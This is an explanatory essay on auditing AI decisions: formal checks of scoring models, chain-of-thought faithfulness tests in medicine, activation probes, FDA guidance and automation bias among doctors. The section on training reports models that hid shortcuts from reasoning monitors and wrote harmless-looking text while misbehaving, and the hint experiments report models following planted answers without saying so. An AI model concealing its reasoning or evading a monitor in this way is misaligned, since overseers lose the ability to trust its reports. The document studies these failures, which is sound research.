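A program called a solver can check whether a higher income ever lowers an applicant's score. It searches for two applicants who differ only in income, where the one with the higher income scores lower. If it finds such a pair, anyone can confirm the counterexample. If it proves that no such pair exists, a higher income never lowers the score for any possible applicant.

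*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this method to models of ground movement in earthquakes. The direct check took 480 seconds for one model, so the paper uses a shortcut for models that add up the outputs of many small trees. If raising an input never lowers the output of any single tree, it cannot lower their sum, so the solver can check each tree separately.

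Dana's scorecard passes the same test, and this can be checked by hand. Only the third line uses income, and it goes from 0 to +1 as income rises. If the lender added a line that deducted 2 points for incomes above $200,000, the solver could find two applicants who differ only in income, with the one earning $201,000 scoring 2 points lower than the one earning $199,000.

Other requirements work in the same way.

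| Property | What would violate it | What a proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The lender followed its eligibility rule | An approval that breaks the rule | Whether the rule is fair and the facts are true |
| Higher income never lowers the score | A richer but otherwise identical applicant with a lower score | Whether income has the right weight |
| A prohibited field has no direct effect | Two applicants who differ only in that field and get different scores | Whether other fields stand in for it |
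| A dose stays within a limit | A patient whose dose exceeds the limit | Whether the dose suits the patient |

A model that never receives a prohibited field automatically satisfies the third property. Alcarva's logistic regression would satisfy it for every sensitive attribute it excluded, despite its ratio of 0.67.

The dose limit is just as easy to guarantee. If the software's last step is `dose = min(model's dose, L)`, where L is the limit, the result cannot exceed L whatever dose the model recommends. But if L is set at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight and the record lists a 60 kg patient as weighing 80 kg, the software will allow 800 mg when the patient's true limit is 600 mg, even though the proof that the dose cannot exceed L is still valid.

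These proofs don't require a model that people can read, but they are harder to find for complex models. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Checking that higher income never lowers the score, or that a field has no effect, is co-NP-complete for these networks. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly rule out violations in every network. A network with n units has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, and a proof may have to cover them all.

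Engineers can avoid the search by building the property into the network. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) tests such a design on several datasets. In one, on loan defaults, 5 of the 28 inputs can push the prediction in only one direction.

### Checking the reasoning of a language model

A language model that reads bank statements or medical notes is much harder to replace with a scorecard. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's advice comes from a time when organizations could choose between a readable model and a black box. Leonelli would use the language model only to fill in named variables, such as employment status, income, residency and contribution record for a benefits claim. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then draw the inferences, and an auditor could dispute any link in it.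 But Leonelli regards the translation from text to variables as unsolved. If the language model records a temporary contract as a permanent job, the network's inference may be valid but based on false information.

VeryTrace instead checks what the language model writes. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, describe the process:

1. A language model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the proposed reasoning, so it cannot leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks.
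2. A language model translates the reasoning into small steps, each of which names the earlier facts or steps it uses.
3. Ordinary software checks that no step relies on a later one, recalculates the arithmetic, and tests every constraint that someone could write as a formula, such as "position is not (2, 3)".
4. A language model judges the rest: whether each deduction follows, whether the assumptions fit the problem, whether the steps satisfy constraints stated in words, and whether the conclusion follows.
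5. If a check fails, the original model gets the location of the error and tries again, up to five rounds in all.

The researchers tested three open-weight models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), planning a robot's route through a grid, and working out family relationships from short stories. The table gives the percentage of questions the strongest model answered correctly. That model also did the translating and judging. In the rival method, the model writes questions to check its own draft.

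| Task | Model alone | Rival method | VeryTrace | Calculation checks done by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| Robot planning | 60.3 | 70.0 | 89.3 | 62 to 71 |
| Family relationships | 36.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 2.8 |

The mathematics gain amounts to two more problems out of 30. When the researchers replaced the software checks with more judgments by a language model, the score fell back to 83.3%, so the gain seems to depend on the software. The family stories required almost no calculation, and VeryTrace did no better on them than the rival method. In a separate test on school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

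These gains don't carry over to medicine without a specification. Each AIME problem has one correct answer, a whole number, and a simulator can confirm that the robot reached its target. For the 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, VeryTrace could recalculate the stroke score. But no formula covers the step from that score to a drug that prevents clots, so a language model would have to judge that step, as in the family stories. VeryTrace also treats the facts in the prompt as true, so a kidney result copied from another patient's chart could pass every check.

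A hospital could supply part of a specification, such as dose limits, forbidden drug combinations and guideline thresholds. VeryTrace could then check whether the written reasoning complies with them. In the robot task, any plan that meets the specification is correct, but a statin recommendation may follow the guideline and still be wrong.

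## Written reasoning behind medical recommendations

If a doctor asks a language model about the 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, the model will normally write out some reasoning along with its recommendation. It might add up his stroke score, weigh the score against his risk of bleeding, and conclude that he should take a drug to prevent clots. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It looks like an audit trail because it lists facts in order and ends in a decision, as a doctor's notes do. A hospital could check every step against the patient's chart and the guidelines to find out whether the argument is sound, but it still wouldn't know whether the argument influenced the recommendation.

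Many developers assume that a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought systems. The central claims of about 22% of the papers depended on this assumption. In medicine the share was 14 of 35 papers, and the researchers also checked that count by hand.

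### How an answer can bypass the written reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, both the question and its written reasoning are inputs to the answer, so either can influence it directly. If the question is familiar, the model's internal computation may settle the answer before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the reasoning is an argument for a conclusion the model reached another way.

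Barez and colleagues give an example from simple arithmetic, in which researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model used stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate sums. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as taught in school. That method is correct and the description is plausible, but the description leaves out the stored patterns.

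Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to list every internal operation. Each step should affect the answer, and the answer should depend on the stated steps rather than on something the model left out. An auditor can test this by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

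### Deleting a step

If a reasoning step mattered to a model's answer, removing it should sometimes change the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested this on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with a short quotation from the question. The researchers then asked the question again with one quotation blacked out at a time. The answer changed after only about 10% of the removals.

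This test removes a piece of evidence from the question, not the step itself, and exam questions often repeat their evidence, so the result doesn't show that nine steps in ten did nothing. One question describes a six-month-old boy with light skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of trapped microbes. A model cited the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections" as its first piece of evidence. With that phrase blacked out, a reader could still learn from the next sentence that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, and the hair and blood cells still pointed to the same rare disease. A doctor would make the same diagnosis from the redacted version and would still be right to list the infections among her reasons.

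The same problem arose with the credit model in which correcting either the credit history or the utilization alone changed nothing. To detect such redundancy, the researchers would have to remove steps in combination, and five steps have 31 combinations. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

Chance may push the figure the other way. The researchers ran the models at their default settings, under which the same question can get different answers, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the missing evidence.

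Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing stated steps corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong (31% versus 5% for ChatGPT-5). The researchers take this as a sign that the stated steps weren't determining the answers. However, ChatGPT-5 got only eight of the 100 questions wrong, and a model's confidence is likely to be lowest on the questions it gets wrong, so almost any disturbance might change those answers.

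### Corrupting the chain

A more direct test is to edit the model's reasoning and leave the question unchanged. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, as part of an audit covering 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 generated answers. Of the 30 kinds of edit they used, 17 changed the model's reasoning and 13 changed the question.

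For the edits to the reasoning, they removed the final answer from what a model had written, then cut the text short, deleted a step, altered a number, swapped two steps, reworded it or inserted an irrelevant remark. The model had to continue from the edited version. Across the 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. The largest loss, 4.1 points, came from a model that wrote very little reasoning.

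Some of these edits were mild. The one intended to change a decisive detail shifted a randomly chosen number in the text by at most seven, and that number could be the 2 in "Step 2". The rewording edit replaced terms such as "multiply" and "divide", which are more common in school mathematics than in medicine.

The model could also still read the question, so it could repair the damage. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. In their example, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. The model that mixed up its patient's age, weight and kidney test but still got the right stroke score may have done something similar. Silent correction proves that the written steps are not the whole computation, but they may still have contributed to the answer.

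Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example when an edit turns five right answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones.

Xu and colleagues then tested nine openly available models, each with written reasoning and answering directly. Reasoning lowered the median model's accuracy by 0.4 points. They conclude that medical reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. The median result supports this conclusion, but some individual results don't. Asking for reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 12.1 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 10.7 points, which could not have happened if the reasoning had no influence on the answers.

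Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found similar losses in a much larger study. They gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, such as extracting diagnoses from hospital notes. When instructed to reason step by step, 82 of the models (86.3%) scored lower. Weaker models lost the most, but even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points. The losses were larger when the reasoning was longer, and smaller when it covered more of the medical concepts in the note. Part of the loss may come from the longer instruction rather than the reasoning. Even so, the written reasoning seems to affect the answer in some models and make it worse, which is evidence against the idea that it never has any effect.

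### Changing a clinical fact

The other 13 kinds of edit in Xu and colleagues' audit changed the question, and the model had to solve the new version from the beginning. Some edits changed "reports" to "does not report", "mild" to "severe", or a patient's age from 45 to 75. If the reasoning records how the model used the evidence, it should change when the evidence does.

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which of four drugs is given to prevent acute mountain sickness. The model reasoned about that condition and correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers replaced "acute" with "chronic", the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness" and chose the same drug. The new reasoning is mistaken because it discusses a condition that the question no longer mentions, but the answer isn't necessarily wrong, since acetazolamide may still be the best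 of the four options.

Xu and colleagues measure how often this happens with the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR). For each edit, let U be 1 if the new reasoning registers the changed fact and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it stays the same. Then

CDR = P(U = 0 and F = 0),

which is the share of edits after which neither the reasoning nor the answer responds. They calculated it over edits to age, sex, severity and negation. The average was 72.9% for 11 of the models. The researchers had not stored the reasoning of the three commercial models, so those have no CDR.

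| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% (the CDR) | 16.6% |

The researchers used a keyword rule to check whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact. When a language model judged this by meaning instead, the CDR was 74.3%, so the choice of method made little difference.

The 72.9% is nevertheless weaker evidence than it looks. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and agreed that the original answer was still at least arguably defensible for 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the verdict depends on whether the reasoning mentioned the change. But a model might read the patient's new age, correctly treat it as irrelevant and leave it out, as a doctor would in a short note. The CDR counts both this and real misreadings, such as the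 one about mountain sickness, as decoupling.

The results in the right-hand column of the table are more troubling, although Xu and colleagues emphasize them less. The edit changed the answer in 19.5% of cases, and in 85% of those the reasoning didn't mention the new fact, so a reader couldn't tell what had caused the change. Both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers to be harmful. In one, the classification of a patient with signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) changed to non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

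Meditron-7B (25.6%) and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (50.9%) had a much lower CDR than the other models, but they weren't reading more faithfully. Their answers changed without any mention of the new fact in 52.5% and 35.8% of cases, respectively. An auditor who looked only at the CDR would have ranked Meditron-7B, the most erratic model, as the best.

The panel of models also limits what the average shows about current systems. All 11 models with a CDR are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two of them wrote only about 21 words of reasoning per question, which left little room to mention anything, and the average without them is 68.5%. The commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

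How much a model relies on its written reasoning may depend as much on the question as on the model. Naming the drug that prevents mountain sickness mostly takes recall, and a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to work it out on the page, but treating a patient with several illnesses and a long record may require intermediate steps. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available tests in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and found that faithfulness was the part of clinical reasoning that researchers measure worst. Their search, which wasn't exhaustive, found only one study that removed parts of a clinical explanation to see whether the answer changed, and that study used multiple-choice questions. They also cite evidence that a model's exam score only weakly predicts whether it will be right about real patients.

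### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a reason, rather than remove one, and check whether the model reports using it. Afolabi and colleagues ended each of their 100 questions with a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. They asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and an answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Acknowledged the hint |
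|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The last column comes from a search for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may miss less explicit acknowledgments. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it acknowledged the hint.

Much of the fourth column probably reflects ordinary obedience, since companies train these models to act on what users tell them. A user who writes that the correct answer is B may seem to be supplying the answer key. A less direct cue had almost no effect. When Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples whose correct answer was always B, the models then wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Barez and colleagues report that a similar trick lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%, so conclusions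 about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Obedience doesn't explain why the models didn't mention the hint, since a model that follows an instruction could also report doing so. Two of these models gave other reasons for options they would mostly have rejected before seeing the hint. The equivalent in a hospital might be a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis. If the model adopts that diagnosis and justifies it from the symptoms alone, the doctor will mistake the repeated suggestion for an independent second opinion.

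### When leaving something out is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that tests of this kind treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A network carries out many operations at once, so an explanation a few sentences long has to leave most of them out, but it may still describe part of what happened.

Zaman and Srivastava tested mostly small models on general-knowledge questions with three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, a label hidden in the formatting, and black squares beside an option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations from the small models failed to mention it. They then replaced each of those explanations entirely with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the explanations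 still affected the answer even though they omitted the hint.

To measure that effect, they separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

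where the hinted chain is the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint, and both effects are averages over many questions. Suppose the probability starts at 0.10. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but keeping the new reasoning raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35, and the reasoning carries more of the hint's influence than the hint itself does. With the professor's hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

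This is good evidence that such reasoning is more than an afterthought. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that contains a persuasive argument for it, and the reader still won't learn that the argument came from the hint. In some fields, auditors are also entitled to demand complete reasons. A US lender that uses a scoring system may not leave a principal reason out of a denial letter, even if the reasons it does give are relevant. By that standard, a hint that reverses a diagnosis is surely a principal reason.

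Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models mention hints more often if they get more chances. They sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 explanations, the probability approached 0.9 for one small model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They read the rise as a sign that the explanations are merely incomplete. But this probability rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. A model that did so at random in 13% of its explanations would score 1 − 0.87^16, or 0.89, yet a doctor who reads one explanation would see the hint mentioned only 13% of the time. With the hidden label and the black squares, the small models hardly improved with more explanations.

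### Explanations that help predict a model's behavior

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from a test of whether they help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help because it should reveal the model's criteria. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Three of their seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer.

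In a typical trial, a model reads a short profile of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees that decision and the profile of another patient who differs in one or two respects. It predicts what the first model will decide about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

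gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 more correct predictions per hundred.

To test whether any sensible medical explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from other models that had reached the same decision. These helped less, even when they came from stronger models. A model's account of its own decision therefore seems to contain some information that another model can't supply.

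Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. For the leading commercial models, the rate was around 6% to 9%. In a test about an unavoidable car accident, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. With the men and women swapped, it swerved into the men. A reader who sees only one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

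These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that damaging a model's reasoning rarely changes its answer. A model might recommend statins to everyone above a certain risk because of patterns it learned in training, and then write that it recommends statins above that risk. That sentence would not affect the recommendation, but it would be true and would help a doctor predict the model's next recommendation. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that decorative reasoning doesn't necessarily misdescribe the process behind the answer.

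Barez and colleagues object to treating written reasoning as sufficient without further checks, but they recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. They accept that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, in which case the text is part of the computation. They answer the objection that people also rationalize their decisions by arguing that a professional's account can be compared with documents and other evidence, and that developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to hide its aims.

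An auditor can use both sets of findings by treating an explanation as a prediction of how the model behaves and testing it. If a model attributes its recommendation to the patient's blood pressure, the auditor can lower the blood pressure in the record and run the model again. An auditor with that much access could run the same test without reading the explanation, so the explanation mainly saves time in deciding what to vary. A patient or doctor who has only the text gets a somewhat better idea of how the model behaves but can't check whether this case is an exception.

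### How training changes what models write

The link between a model's reasoning and its answers can also weaken during training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Baker and others. Models that lost reward when a monitor flagged their reasoning learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

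A medical developer could make the same mistake with good intentions by rewarding a model whenever clinicians rate its reasoning as clear and consistent with guidelines. The model can earn the reward by basing its recommendations on better reasons, or by writing better reasons for whatever it was going to recommend anyway. Both would get the same ratings, because the ratings measure how plausible the text is. An auditor should ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalized the written reasoning, and should give that reasoning less weight if so.

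Some kinds of training seem to make models more open. In a test reported by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training. DeepSeek-R1's rate was about 39% in another study that used different hints, so it varies from test to test. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may also be less text to examine in future.

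### Internal activations as evidence

An auditor who distrusts the text could instead examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a question. This trace isn't written for a reader, so it isn't shaped to persuade one, but someone has to work out what the numbers represent.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this with 400 short medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%) in its written responses. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a case is hazardous. The probe's AUC, which measures how well it ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, was 98.2%. The researchers call this 53-point difference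 a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

This gap is probably greatly overstated. The keyword search used to detect hazard warnings missed many that were phrased in the third person, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A refined search raised the model's measured rate of flagging hazards from 45.1% to 72.9%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. Subtracting this rate from the AUC is also questionable, because AUC involves no threshold, while the rate depends on how readily the model raises an alarm.

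The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients' records. The physician's half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages contained 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that could only distinguish the two sources would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe's AUC was 98.2%, so it probably detected something about the hazards themselves, but the score doesn't show how much. It scored 95.4% even on the activations of an early layer, where a network has done little processing, which suggests that fairly superficial features of the text were enough.

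Even an excellent probe would show only that the activations contain information about the hazard, not that the model used it. Basu and colleagues tested this by changing the activations and checking whether the model then flagged the hazards it had missed. One method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazardous cases, but amplifying the 20 strongest didn't change any responses. The most successful method pushed the activations in the direction typical of correctly flagged cases. The model then flagged 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but no longer correctly flagged 4 of the 65 it had caught. Features can therefore be strongly associated with a hazard without controlling the response, just as a written reason can fit a recommendation without having produced it.

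The study tested only two small models on one task, so bigger models and better methods may give different results. For now, Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe more modestly, as an alarm that runs beside the model and sends suspicious cases to a person. A hospital could validate such an alarm on past cases, as it would any other test. But it would need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell their models as an online service rarely provide. The alarm would also give the doctor no reasons, so she would have to find the hazard in the patient's record herself.

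## Human review of a recommendation and its stated basis

Many rules on medical AI rely on the doctor who receives its advice to provide the check that the software lacks. The idea is that a qualified person who can see the basis for a recommendation will recognize a bad one. When the advice comes from a language model, the doctor would mainly be judging whether the stated reasons are sound, because she usually can't tell whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

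### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to review

In the United States, whether health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation helps determine which software the government regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises these professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) don't apply to it. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains the four conditions for this exemption. First, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. Second, it must work from medical information, such as test results and guidelines. Third, it must support a professional's judgment without directing it. Fourth, it must enable her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily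 on them.

For this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

1. What the software is for, who should use it, and for which patients.
2. Which medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
3. How the developer built and validated the software, in plain language, including the data used, the results of clinical studies, and any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or uneven.
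4. The relevant facts about the patient in question, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may find another way to make independent review possible. But if the professional can't review the basis for a recommendation, the software is a device, and the developer may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The developer discloses the software's purpose and users, and trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The software still doesn't qualify for an exemption, because the doctor can't see which facts it took from the record, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Software that lists treatments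 in order of priority for a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat could remain exempt if it showed how his details matched the clinical guideline's criteria.

The condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but it doesn't ask for evidence of how often doctors catch wrong recommendations. So software could meet the condition even if all the doctors using it approved every recommendation.

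The FDA recognizes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Because this tendency grows under time pressure, the agency holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Decisions in an ordinary clinic with a full waiting room presumably don't count as urgent, though the doctors there may have only a minute for each recommendation.

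### From noticing a problem to overruling the system

To correct a wrong recommendation, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, find the relevant evidence, judge it correctly, and overrule the system. If she completes each step 80% of the time when she reaches it, she corrects 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the errors.

Reviewers need time and some reason for suspicion to notice a problem. The officer who confirmed Dana's refusal after 40 seconds had seen a score slightly below the threshold and a missed payment, so the refusal looked ordinary. If a system is usually right, its users also learn that checking more closely seldom reveals a problem.

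A longer trace can make the evidence harder to find. In *Research with AI Agents*, a position article on medical research, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue that the recorded reasoning of AI agents is usually too long for people to review. At 240 words a minute, a doctor would need 50 minutes to read a 12,000-word trace, before checking any of it against the patient's record. A summary would save time but might omit the step that went wrong. The FDA asks developers to put the most relevant information first, but this helps only if the developers or the software can tell what is relevant to an error that nobody has noticed yet.

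References shorten the search, but they can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. Lotz and Wenzel cite evidence that when current models search the web, roughly a quarter to a half of their citations lead to a real source on the right topic that doesn't support the specific claim. A doctor who sees a reference to a respected guideline would have to open it to find out whether it supports the claim.

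A fluent argument may affect how a reviewer reads the evidence. One model confused its patient's age with his weight and a kidney test but still got his stroke score right. A doctor who knew the score was right might well read the faulty steps charitably. The reviewer's skill matters too. Lotz and Wenzel worry that people who have never done an analysis themselves won't be able to judge whether an agent has done it properly.

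Finally, overruling the system can be risky for the reviewer. If a doctor follows its advice and the patient is harmed, she can blame the software, but if she rejects good advice, there is a record that she was warned. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that medical organizations want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If that is true, it is also a reason not to rely on doctors to evaluate each recommendation.

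Encouraging reviewers to overrule more often may catch more errors, but it can also lead them to overrule correct recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations for patients, of which 40 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 41% of the errors corrects about 16. If she also mistakenly overrules 2% of the 960 correct recommendations, she introduces about 19 new errors, leaving about three more than there would have been without her review.

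### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can test this kind of review by giving reviewers advice that the researchers know is wrong. The best-known medical experiment is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read short cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw were deliberately biased. For example, one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction, which should have shown them when a model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

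| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73% without AI. The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11.3 percentage points lost with the biased model, but this could have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up the loss. A heatmap is also a poor statement of reasons, because it shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how.

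The problem seems to persist even though language models give reasons in words and doctors have since become more familiar with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) was a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

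The trial was small, and real wrong answers may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. But the doctors had twelve minutes per case, recent training and no patients waiting, which are better conditions than most reviewers can expect.

### Recruiters and lenders

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers matched the quality of the résumés and used names and memberships to suggest that a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even though they considered it poor or unimportant.

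These reviewers could not have detected the bias from the résumés in front of them. If two candidates are equally good, choosing either is defensible, so even a careful recruiter who checks the stated reasons for one choice will find nothing wrong. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices across many candidates.

Warnings may help a little. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype.

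The closest comparison for lending is an older study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Green and Chen asked members of the public recruited online, rather than loan officers, to make predictions about loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of an algorithm's forecast. The forecasts improved their predictions, but participants couldn't accurately judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and they didn't adjust their reliance on the algorithm to match how well it performed. Loan officers have more experience, but many never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they get little feedback to learn from.

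### Reviewers with independent evidence

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments don't test it fairly. They can argue that a doctor should compare a recommendation with evidence the machine didn't produce, such as the scan, the laboratory report or the guideline itself, rather than judge it from the machine's own account. Dana's officer could have caught the lender's mistake by comparing the date of birth on her application with the one in the credit bureau's file.

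Access to such evidence isn't enough, however. The clinicians in the 2023 experiment could see the X-rays, and the 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) could see the mammograms they were asked to assign to standard categories of suspicion. Before choosing a category, the radiologists saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the most experienced only 46%.

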